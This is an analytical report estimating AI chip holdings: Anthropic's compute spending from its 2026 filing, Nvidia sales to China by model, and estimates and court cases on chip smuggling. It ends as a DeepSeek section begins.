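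A CoreWeave securities filing provides a firmer test of the conversion from power to chips. The company reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts at the end of 2024. That year it added 197,000 GPUs, almost certainly Hoppers, and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Epoch AI's general method gives 1,454 watts, about 1 percent less. This is good evidence for the Hopper conversion, but it doesn't test the conversion for Blackwells, which supplied most of OpenAI's computing speed by the end of 2025.

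### Anthropic's filing

Epoch AI has weaker evidence for its Anthropic estimate, which relies on a rival's figure. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, only 42 percent as much as OpenAI. The same percentage of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents would be about 730,000, which is below the low end of Epoch AI's interval. That figure could be too low, because Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year and also uses many Google and Amazon chips, which are probably cheaper to rent than Nvidia's.

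Anthropic's 2026 filing to sell shares can be used to check press reports of its spending. In May, Epoch AI cited reports that the company spent around $3 billion on compute in the first quarter and would spend $6 billion in the second. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the filing gives $8.945 billion for the two quarters together, less than 1 percent below the reported total. Because the reports came before the filing, this close match makes similar press figures for earlier years more credible.

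The filing also supports Epoch AI's decision to treat Anthropic as a tenant. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, while Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a lower figure for planned spending. These sums are mostly for future capacity, so they are of little use for estimating how many chips Anthropic was already using.

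Even the $8.945 billion is only a loose guide to the number of chips. It would have paid for an average of 1.03 million H100-equivalents over the six months at $2.00 per H100-equivalent hour, or 1.58 million at $1.30. Anthropic was adding capacity quickly, so its average for those months should have been higher than its total at the end of 2025. Only the 1.58 million figure is above Epoch AI's central estimate of 1.19 million for that date, but 1.03 million is possible if the true total was near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

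Some contracts fall well outside that price range. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for the chips it rents at Colossus 1 and 2. At an assumed price of $2.00 an hour per H100-equivalent, that would pay for about 860,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI's figures for mid-2026 imply that Anthropic was using only about 300,000 at the two sites.

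## Nvidia chips sold legally to China

Estimates of how many Nvidia chips have gone to China also start from the company's accounts. Export rules make estimating somewhat easier, because for much of the period since 2022 Nvidia could sell China only chip models designed for that market. But Nvidia doesn't publish chip counts for China, and its reported China revenue includes much more than sales of AI chips shipped there.

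### Which chips Nvidia could sell

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the A100 and of the H100, which Nvidia was just starting to ship. Nvidia replaced them with modified versions, the A800 and H800, which the US banned a year later. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800. From February 2024 Nvidia sold China the H20, a much slower Hopper chip, until the US began requiring a licence for it in April 2025. The H200 became eligible for licences in January 2026.

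ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates legal sales of each model before the H200:

| Chip | Period of legal sale | Chips sold | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 |
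| H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
| H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| All four | | 1,931,000 | 0.23 | 441,000 |

The H20 makes up 77 percent of these chips but only half of their computing speed, so a count that doesn't separate the models is of little use. Epoch AI wrote that China legally received roughly one million Nvidia GPUs in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s. In computing speed, a million H800s would equal a million H100s, while a million H20s would equal only 150,000. Since the US had banned the H800 in 2023, nearly all of the GPUs China received in 2024 were probably H20s.

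Counting H20s in H100-equivalents understates their value for serving users, because the H20 can read its memory very quickly. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for that work.

### Rebuilding the H20 count

ChinaTalk took its Nvidia figures from Epoch AI's sales data, so the two are really one estimate. The firmest input is Nvidia's own. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025. For the year before that, Epoch AI assumed that H20s brought in 13 percent of Nvidia's AI computing revenue, because China accounted for about 13 percent of the company's revenue in 2024. With Epoch AI's middle prices, the calculation is:

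Year to January 2025: 0.13 × $102.3 billion ÷ $12,200 ≈ 1.09 million H20s

Quarter to April 2025: $4.6 billion ÷ $11,400 ≈ 0.40 million H20s

The sum is 1.49 million chips, which matches ChinaTalk's figure. The revenue comes to $17.9 billion, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) likewise puts H20 imports at almost $18 billion. Epoch AI's full price ranges imply a total of 1.24 to 1.79 million chips.

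Reuters reported in February 2025 that analysts estimated Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024, worth over $12 billion. This is close to the 1.09 million above, but Epoch AI based the chip prices in its estimate on the same report, so the agreement is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

Epoch AI's ranges for the earlier models are similarly narrow. For the first quarter of 2023, it estimates that Nvidia sold 22,000 to 38,000 A800s and 6,000 to 9,300 H800s. The A100 figure is the weakest, because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide and analysts have to guess China's share. Epoch AI's sales data start in 2022, so if ChinaTalk's A100 count comes from those data, it may leave out chips that China bought in 2020 and 2021.

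ChinaTalk's 90 percent interval for all legal purchases is 395,000 to 570,000 H100-equivalents, including about 22,000 from AMD. ChinaTalk doesn't subtract worn-out chips. The A100s and A800s, which together equal about 100,000 H100s, are now old enough that many may have stopped working.

### Revenue from "China"

Until late 2025, Nvidia based its geographic figures on where it sent the bill. The billing location could differ from the chips' destination, most clearly in Singapore, where Nvidia billed companies for chips that went to data centres in other countries. An analyst who treated billing location as destination would have placed far too many chips in Singapore and too few elsewhere.

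Nvidia now groups revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters and has recalculated earlier years in the same way. The new table, in Nvidia's *Segment Information*, has no line for Singapore. It also gives a much higher figure for China in the year to January 2025:

| Basis | Revenue | Number of H20s it would buy at $12,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with headquarters in China | $25.0 billion | 2.05 million |
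| Earlier share of about 13 percent of total revenue | $17 billion | 1.39 million |
| Epoch AI's assumption for H20s alone | $13.3 billion | 1.09 million |

Someone who took the top figure to be H20 sales would nearly double the count without misreading anything in Nvidia's accounts.

Much of Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China comes from products other than H20s. From late April to late July 2025, Nvidia needed a licence to export H20s to China, and the US granted none until August, so H20 sales there should have been close to zero. These customers still paid Nvidia $4.0 billion that quarter, according to Nvidia (2026). For the full year to January 2026, the figure was $19.7 billion, of which H20 sales in China made up less than a quarter. The rest probably includes gaming and workstation cards, networking equipment and chips for Chinese companies' data centres abroad,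 but Nvidia doesn't publish the split.

The headquarters method can also miss chips that go to China. If a Taiwanese firm buys Nvidia's chips, builds them into servers and sells those to a Chinese company, the revenue counts as Taiwanese. Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers that year was for end customers in the United States and Europe. The remainder could have been as much as $10 billion, and Nvidia doesn't say how much of it was for Chinese buyers.

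### Write-downs and orders

When the US restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it no longer expected to sell and supplies it had already agreed to buy. The charge is evidence of how many more H20s Nvidia had planned to sell, but it can't be added to sales. It is also hard to convert into a number of chips, because it reflects Nvidia's costs rather than its selling prices. If an H20 cost half its $11,400 price to make, the charge would represent about 790,000 chips. At Nvidia's average gross margin of 75 percent, it would represent twice as many.

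The H20 licences of August 2025 led to very few deliveries. Large orders fell through that autumn because of political problems and Chinese competition, according to VectorShift's summary of an earnings call. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* puts total revenue under the licences at about $60 million, enough for roughly 5,000 H20s. An estimate that counted the orders as deliveries would have been far too high.

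### H200s in 2026

The H200 makes such mistakes more costly, because it has over six times the H20's processing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. At least five different figures could pass for the number of H200s that China received in 2026:

| Stage | Reported figure | H200s |
|---|---|---|
| US licences | Up to 100,000 chips for each of ten companies | Up to 1 million |
| Chips waiting in Hong Kong, November | About 600,000 | 600,000 |
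| Imports that Beijing might approve, July | Fewer than 200,000 | Under 200,000 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales, quarter to 25 October | $2.4 billion | About 94,000 at $25,600 each |
| Deliveries to the mainland | About 10,000 for each of several companies | Tens of thousands |

The limit per company comes from James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), which also reports that most of each allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, were the first reported recipients, with about 10,000 chips each by August (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Beijing was limiting imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology.

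The $2.4 billion is the only figure in the table that comes directly from Nvidia. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave the figure on 17 November and said that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She didn't explain why. The sales were about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter.

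Converting the $2.4 billion into a chip count is less certain than usual. Epoch AI's 2025 price range of $22,000 to $30,000 for Hopper chips gives 80,000 to 109,000 chips. But the US requires Nvidia to bring these H200s into the country for inspection, which incurs a 25 percent tariff. If Nvidia added the tariff to the price, the same revenue would correspond to only about 75,000 chips.

Two people familiar with the matter gave Reuters the figure of 600,000, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). This figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,600 each, the stockpile would have cost $15.4 billion, but customers headquartered in China paid Nvidia $12.4 billion for all products in the six months to July 2026. Nvidia may have sold many of the H200s to Taiwanese server makers, whose payments rose from $12.0 billion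 in the first quarter of that period to $27.0 billion in the second, although new American data centres could explain that rise just as well. The sources' number may also be wrong.

Prices support the view that few H200s had reached the mainland. By the end of October, sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Growing demand could explain some of the increase, but prices would probably not have tripled if hundreds of thousands of H200s had arrived.

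### Workstation cards

Estimates also depend on what the analyst counts as an AI chip. The research firm IDC put Nvidia's 2025 shipments to China at about 2.2 million cards, or 55 percent of the market, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's H20 revenue from late January 2025 onwards corresponds to only about 410,000 chips, less than a fifth of that number.

Smuggled chips can't explain most of the difference, since Epoch AI's central estimate is that 280,000 were smuggled that year. IDC probably included cheaper server and workstation cards, which Epoch AI leaves out. Nvidia's revenue is consistent with this. If all the other revenue from customers headquartered in China that year had come from the remaining 1.8 million cards, they would have cost about $8,400 each. Because that revenue also included gaming cards and other products, the true average must have been lower, unless many of the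 cards came through foreign server makers.

Leaving these cards out may soon cause a larger error. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a model that Nvidia can export to China. At list price they would cost over $35 billion, which is nearly as much per card as an H20. Even if each card had only half the H20's computing speed, 3 million would provide as much computing power as about 220,000 H100s, or all the H20s that Nvidia sold to China. The cards have only been ordered, and the experience with the H20 is a reason not to count them yet.

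### Chinese computing abroad

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, which US rules generally allow except for certain banned uses and customers. ChinaTalk estimates that they had access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents this way (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than twice the computing power of all the Nvidia chips they had legally imported.

ChinaTalk started from known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and gave each a range of possible sizes. Among these projects, a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance adds the most uncertainty. ChinaTalk then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered projects. This multiplier is largely a guess, and none of the four big American cloud companies that ChinaTalk asked would say how much of their computing Chinese customers use.

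Other evidence does little to narrow the range. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent worldwide. Chinese companies can't have rented more than that, but it is nearly nine times ChinaTalk's central estimate.

Nvidia's accounts are of limited help because they assign revenue to the country where the customer is headquartered, not to the country of the company using the chips. If ByteDance buys chips for its own site in Malaysia, the revenue is counted as Chinese, but if Oracle buys them and rents them to ByteDance, it is counted as American. Adding ChinaTalk's overseas estimate to a count based on revenue from customers headquartered in China will therefore count some chips twice.

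ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this overseas capacity for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This seems too pessimistic, because although delays matter a great deal between chips working on the same model, those chips can all be in one Malaysian data centre while the engineers work from Beijing. A reader of the article made a similar objection and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

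### China's total

The four older models are equivalent to about 441,000 H100s. The H200s that reached the mainland in 2026 add at least 20,000, or about 94,000 if every chip behind Nvidia's $2.4 billion arrived. China's legally bought Nvidia stock is therefore roughly 460,000 to 540,000 H100-equivalents in late 2026, before subtracting worn-out chips. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 for smuggled chips would bring the country's total Nvidia stock to 1.1 to 1.2 million.

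ChinaTalk's total for all the AI computing available to China is much higher, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It includes the capacity abroad and 904,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese-made chips. Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, got nearly the same total by estimating how much computing China's AI models need, and the two authors compared results only after finishing. Their agreement is some evidence for the total but a poor test of the figure for legal Nvidia sales, which make up only about a sixth of it and could be wrong by half without changing the total much.

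Another possible check is a Chinese government speech that, according to a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article, put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025 (one petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s). The comment doesn't include the number format officials used to measure speed. If they used 16-bit numbers, the total equals about 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's figures imply for chips inside China. With 8-bit numbers, it equals only about 800,000.

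The H200s in Hong Kong could soon make all these totals outdated. If there really are 600,000 and Beijing lets them in, they would add more computing power than all the Nvidia chips China had legally bought by the end of 2025.

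## Nvidia chips smuggled into China

Nvidia's accounts record chips that are later smuggled into China as sales to the first buyer, often a company in Southeast Asia. Smuggling therefore changes where chips are but not the world total. Neither Nvidia nor any government publishes the number of chips smuggled. Outsiders estimate it by surveying resellers in China, adding up reported cases and allowing for undetected ones, looking for odd patterns in trade records, and comparing the chips in Chinese data centres with what China could legally have bought.

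Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China have risen sharply. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of restricted chips in 2023, or perhaps a few thousand. It also gave even odds that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 in 2024. CNAS's follow-up report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), put the 2024 total between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000, eleven times the earlier figure for that year.

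### Counting the resellers

Selling restricted chips isn't illegal within China, so resellers advertise openly and outsiders can count them. The main calculation in the 2025 CNAS report is:

smuggled chips per year = resellers × chips sold per reseller per month × 12

The Wall Street Journal found about 70 sellers in mid-2024 and verified 25. Some of the others may have had nothing to sell, and some sellers may never advertise, so Grunewald and Fist assumed that there were between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month, which gives 117,000 chips a year.

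Varying the number of resellers within its range moves this result between 59,000 and 234,000. Varying the sales per reseller moves it between 15,000 and 900,000, so this assumption is why the overall range is so wide.

The low end is plausible. Seventeen chips a month is about 200 a year, the average that Grunewald and Fist calculated from press reports. They allowed for much higher sales because reporters had also found single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the largest smugglers may avoid reporters. Most of their central estimate therefore comes from an unknown number of big sellers.

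The two researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs for server listings and 400 for card listings. If every listing had that much behind it, the total would be:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 ≈ 98,000 GPUs

Grunewald and Fist treat this mainly as evidence that a market exists, rather than as support for the model. Sellers can lie about their stock, several brokers may advertise the same servers, and the stock on one day is not the same as a year's sales.

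They gave a 20 percent chance that smugglers also used a second route in 2024, in which cloud companies in South or Southeast Asia order chips in bulk and send some on to China. They assumed that this route, if used, involved one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them. These ranges imply between 4,000 and nearly a million smuggled chips a year. The two largest cases to emerge since then look more like this route than like smuggling through small resellers, so 20 percent was probably too low.

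The Financial Times measured smuggling more directly in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (July 2025). According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*, the newspaper used sales contracts and other evidence to count at least $1 billion of sales in the three months after the US restricted the H20. The most popular model was Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip that the US had never allowed it to sell in China. One distributor compared the trade to a seafood market and said there was "no shortage".

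The number of chips that $1 billion represents depends on whether it was the resale price in China or the price the server maker charged. Epoch AI treats it as the resale price, which it thinks can be 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's price, and estimates about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. Using a manufacturer's price of about $31,000 per chip would give 32,000 chips.

### Scaling up the known cases

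In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines a reseller model with a calculation based on reported cases. Epoch AI compiled these cases from indictments and investigative journalism, leaving out attempts known to have failed. They total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.

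Two cases account for 89 percent of that computing speed. In one, American prosecutors allege that people connected with the server maker Super Micro sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that these servers held about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, equivalent to 141,000 H100s.

The other large case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, but that Nvidia had found servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. No court has heard this case, and the missing chips could be in storage or in a third country, so Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of them went to China. It attributes $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of smuggled hardware to the Super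 Micro case.

With the midpoints of those ranges, the list shrinks to about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then allows for false or exaggerated reports and for smuggling that nobody has detected:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share of allegations that are accurate ÷ detection rate

191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's own median from this method is 530,000, because it draws each input from a range instead of using midpoints. The simpler version shows how much each assumption matters:

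| Assumption changed | Result (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| None | 610,000 |
| Detection rate of 10% | 1.53 million |
| Detection rate of 80% | 190,000 |
| 61% of allegations accurate | 470,000 |
| 94% of allegations accurate | 720,000 |
| No Megaspeed chips reached China | 435,000 |
| All missing Megaspeed chips reached China | 790,000 |

The detection rate matters most by far and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI based its 25 percent estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 percent) and corporate fraud (about 33 percent). It argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals. Epoch AI gives the upper end of its range as 80 percent in the main text but 60 percent in a note.

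Epoch AI's reseller model gives a higher median of 700,000 and an even wider interval, 230,000 to 2.3 million. It uses CNAS's ranges for 2024 but widens the range for the number of resellers to between 20 and 200 for 2025, when reporters published fewer counts. Epoch AI also simulates resellers' sales differently, using a compromise between two methods. Drawing one average for all resellers makes the range very wide because every reseller is large or small at once, while drawing each reseller's sales separately makes the errors mostly cancel. Epoch AI then added about a fifth for chips that buyers import without a reseller.

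Epoch AI averaged the two methods' simulated results, which gave a lower limit of 290,000, higher than that of either method. Averaging narrows a range properly only if the methods' errors are unrelated, and here they may not be. For example, Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the $1 billion of chips reported by the Financial Times may be Super Micro's.

The published estimates look fairly consistent:

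| Estimate | Smuggled chips (90% interval) | Top of interval ÷ bottom | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, for 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 45 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI, for 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 6.7 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk, for 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 3.2 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI, for 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 6.8 | 480,000 |

ChinaTalk built its 2025 figure on CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about resellers, so if those assumptions are wrong, all three estimates are too. The estimates differ more in total computing power than in chip counts because Epoch AI assumed newer chips, with B200s and B300s making up about half of those smuggled in 2025.

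### Trade records and data centres

Grunewald and Fist compared Singapore's 18 percent share of Nvidia's 2024 revenue with the number of AI companies founded in all of Southeast Asia since 2013, which was only about 300, fewer than in Germany. The comparison is weak because many of the chips that Nvidia billed to Singapore went elsewhere.

Shipments are better evidence than billing addresses. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million a year later and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. But Malaysia was building large data centres, including the one that Oracle runs for ByteDance, and buyers were hurrying to take delivery before new American rules. Before attributing the increase to smuggling, an analyst would need to know how many servers Malaysian data centres had installed.

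*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares two countries' records of the same trade, which avoids the need to estimate local demand. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion difference, because a smuggler has to deceive Malaysian customs but has much less reason to deceive Chinese customs. At the prices and mix of chips in the Super Micro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100-equivalents.

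Smuggling may not explain the whole gap. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they sent them. If servers made in Malaysia reached China through Hong Kong, the two sets of records would disagree even without smuggling. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips. Still, this is the only one of these methods that starts from goods arriving in China, and it doesn't depend on resellers' claims or a guessed detection rate.

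Broader trade data can't isolate smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, based on customs records, that about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. One percentage point of the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 is 200,000, nearly a third of Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling. Subtracting legal imports and Chinese-made chips from the total would therefore leave a figure that mostly reflects rounding error.

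Plans for Chinese data centres offer a simpler comparison, because they include some chip models that the US had never allowed to be sold in China. In 2025 Chinese companies were planning to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips at about three dozen sites, according to Quartz. That is close to CNAS's estimate for 2024, but this is how many chips the companies hoped to obtain. A developer can announce a data centre before finding the chips for it, and may exaggerate its plans to attract investors or local subsidies.

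### What prosecutors have charged

Court cases give firmer numbers, although most are still allegations. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over $390 million of servers shipped to Malaysia. Epoch AI's list has no entry of that size, but its entries for Li Ming ($140 million) and Aperia ($250 million) add up to the same amount. They are very probably two parts of the same case, so adding the $390 million to the list would count it twice.

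EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* counts 14 defendants in five prosecutions. The Super Micro case, made public in March 2026, is by far the largest. Prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Steven Chang, a former general manager of its Taiwan business; and Willy Sun, a broker. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is still at large. Prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

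Two later cases are not on Epoch AI's list. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one Nvidia employee and two from Super Micro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). In October, the FBI arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, over more than $300 million of servers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

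Where the value is known, dividing it by a price per chip gives an estimated number of chips. The prices below come from Epoch AI's conversions, and the same range is used for Lui's servers. For Taiwan, the table assumes the usual eight GPUs per server.

| Case | Value charged | Price per chip | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion | $31,250 | 80,000 |
| Singapore | $390 million | $25,000 | 15,600 |
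| Greg Lui | Over $300 million | $25,000–$31,250 | 9,600–12,000 |
| Hao Global, ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor (US) | – | – | 3,800 |
| Taiwan | – | – | 1,000 |
| Total | About $3.2 billion | | 110,000–112,000 |

Prosecutors most likely valued the servers at what the manufacturers charged for them. Using resale prices instead would considerably lower the estimated number of chips. The smuggled H100s in one reported deal cost $50,000 each, and at that price $3.2 billion would buy 64,000 chips.

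If the allegations are true, this total is a minimum for attempted smuggling, because it leaves out any schemes that investigators missed or haven't made public. It isn't a minimum for the chips that reached China. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that servers worth $510 million, or about 16,000 chips, were shipped in April and May 2025 and reached China. They say most of the other servers also went there, but don't give a value for them. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers (57 percent) arrived. In Singapore, prosecutors have to prove that the men lied about where the servers were going, but not that the servers reached China.

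Prosecutors have specifically alleged that shipments containing about 28,000 of the 110,000 chips reached China. Counting half the Super Micro servers instead of $510 million worth raises the count to about 52,000.

### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia is better placed than any outsider to know where its chips are, and it has repeatedly rejected claims of large-scale smuggling. In 2025 it told the Financial Times that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to PC Gamer. When Anthropic warned of smuggling operations worth hundreds of millions of dollars, an Nvidia spokesperson called the warning "tall tales". *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that Nvidia stressed "strict compliance" with export laws after the Super Micro charges. In November 2026, Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who would report to its board.

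The denials are weak evidence that smuggling is rare. Nvidia usually sells to server makers, whose products may pass through several distributors before reaching a user. Grunewald and Fist point out that American exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, which gives them little reason to investigate what happens further down the supply chain.

Smugglers also prepare for inspections. For an order of 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, a broker in Malaysia set up a shell company with its own website and rented space in a data centre, where the chips stayed for some weeks in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. The chips then went to China. In written testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen described smugglers copying the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines.

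Prosecutors allege something similar in the Super Micro case. The company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer's site in August 2025, but its inspectors had allegedly seen non-working dummies. At eight GPUs each, the real servers would have held about 16,900 chips. In December, according to prosecutors, Sun and others used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers between machines the night before a US government inspection. An inspector from Nvidia or Super Micro could therefore have reported in good faith that all the servers were present when they had already gone to China.

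### Reasons to think the estimates are too high

Scaling up the list of known cases also multiplies any mistakes in it. At a detection rate of 25 percent, each chip wrongly included adds four to the estimate, before the allowance for inaccurate reports. This is why dropping Megaspeed alone lowers the result of the simple calculation above from 610,000 to 435,000 H100-equivalents.

Applying a single detection rate to every case is also doubtful when two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the list. Big schemes involve more people, paperwork and unusual orders, so investigators are probably more likely to find them. Multiplying the two largest cases by four implies that roughly six more schemes of similar size remain undiscovered. Most undetected smuggling seems more likely to be on a smaller scale, which would mean that more than 25 percent of smuggled chips are detected.

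The cases made public since April 2026 are some evidence for this. Even if all of Lui's and the Taiwanese defendants' shipments took place before 2026, they would add only about 7 percent to the chips on Epoch AI's list. If three-quarters of the earlier smuggling had still been hidden, one might have expected the new cases to add more. But seven months is a short period to judge from, and the US government's hold on shipments to Super Micro's buyer came long before the indictment that revealed it.

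Resellers have reasons to exaggerate too. A broker who claims to have thousands of chips looks more reliable to customers, and reporters can rarely check the claim. The New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell restricted chips but spoke to only 11. Grunewald and Fist concede that their method focuses on how smuggling could succeed and probably understates the difficulties.

Seizures are a smaller problem for the estimates. Malaysian customs officers intercepted 72 servers worth S$16.7 million in June 2026 (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026) and another shipment worth $12.2 million in October (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Together they were worth less than 1 percent of the $3.2 billion that prosecutors have charged. Epoch AI's list excludes failed attempts,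 but a reseller's claimed sales might include goods that customs officers later seized.

### Reasons to think they are too low

When Grunewald and Fist wrote, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency responsible for export controls, had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and US officials could not freely investigate inside China. With so little enforcement, a detection rate near 10 percent is at least possible.

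Epoch AI's list also appears to leave out schemes that journalists found. Allen wrote that The Information had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Apart from the Financial Times's total, Epoch AI's reseller cases include only three worth that much. If Allen's summary is accurate, the list may be missing five networks and at least $500 million of sales, though some of those chips may already be counted in its larger cases.

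Public records capture very little of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement documents from July 2025 to January 2026 and found 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that had gone to Hong Kong or mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the flow. They show that the chips reached ordinary Chinese institutions, but their combined value is about half a percent of the value in the Super Micro case, so they can't be used to estimate the total trade.

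The trade gap is the strongest evidence against a very low estimate. If most of the $3.2 billion was smuggled AI servers, Malaysia alone supplied around 180,000 H100-equivalents in two years. The total would also include chips that smugglers sent by other routes or declared as something else, so a few hundred thousand is quite likely. A total above a million would require several more schemes as large as Super Micro's, and there is no direct evidence of those.

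None of these estimates covers 2026, and the growth from 2024 to 2025 is a poor guide to it. The prosecutions have broken up several large operations, and the rise in H200 prices in China suggests that supply tightened. In November the US announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer was headquartered in the United States. Smugglers who had used front companies in those countries would have to find another route or get an American company to buy for them.

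## The dispute over DeepSeek's GPU holdings

The best-known dispute over a single Chinese company's chips concerns DeepSeek. It became heated in January 2025, when the R1 model made the company famous abroad. Some people cited the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek had used to train V3, the model R1 was built on, while others cited a figure of 50,000 H100s. The two numbers don't conflict, because the first is for one training run and the second is for the company's supposed total stock.

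### The claims in order

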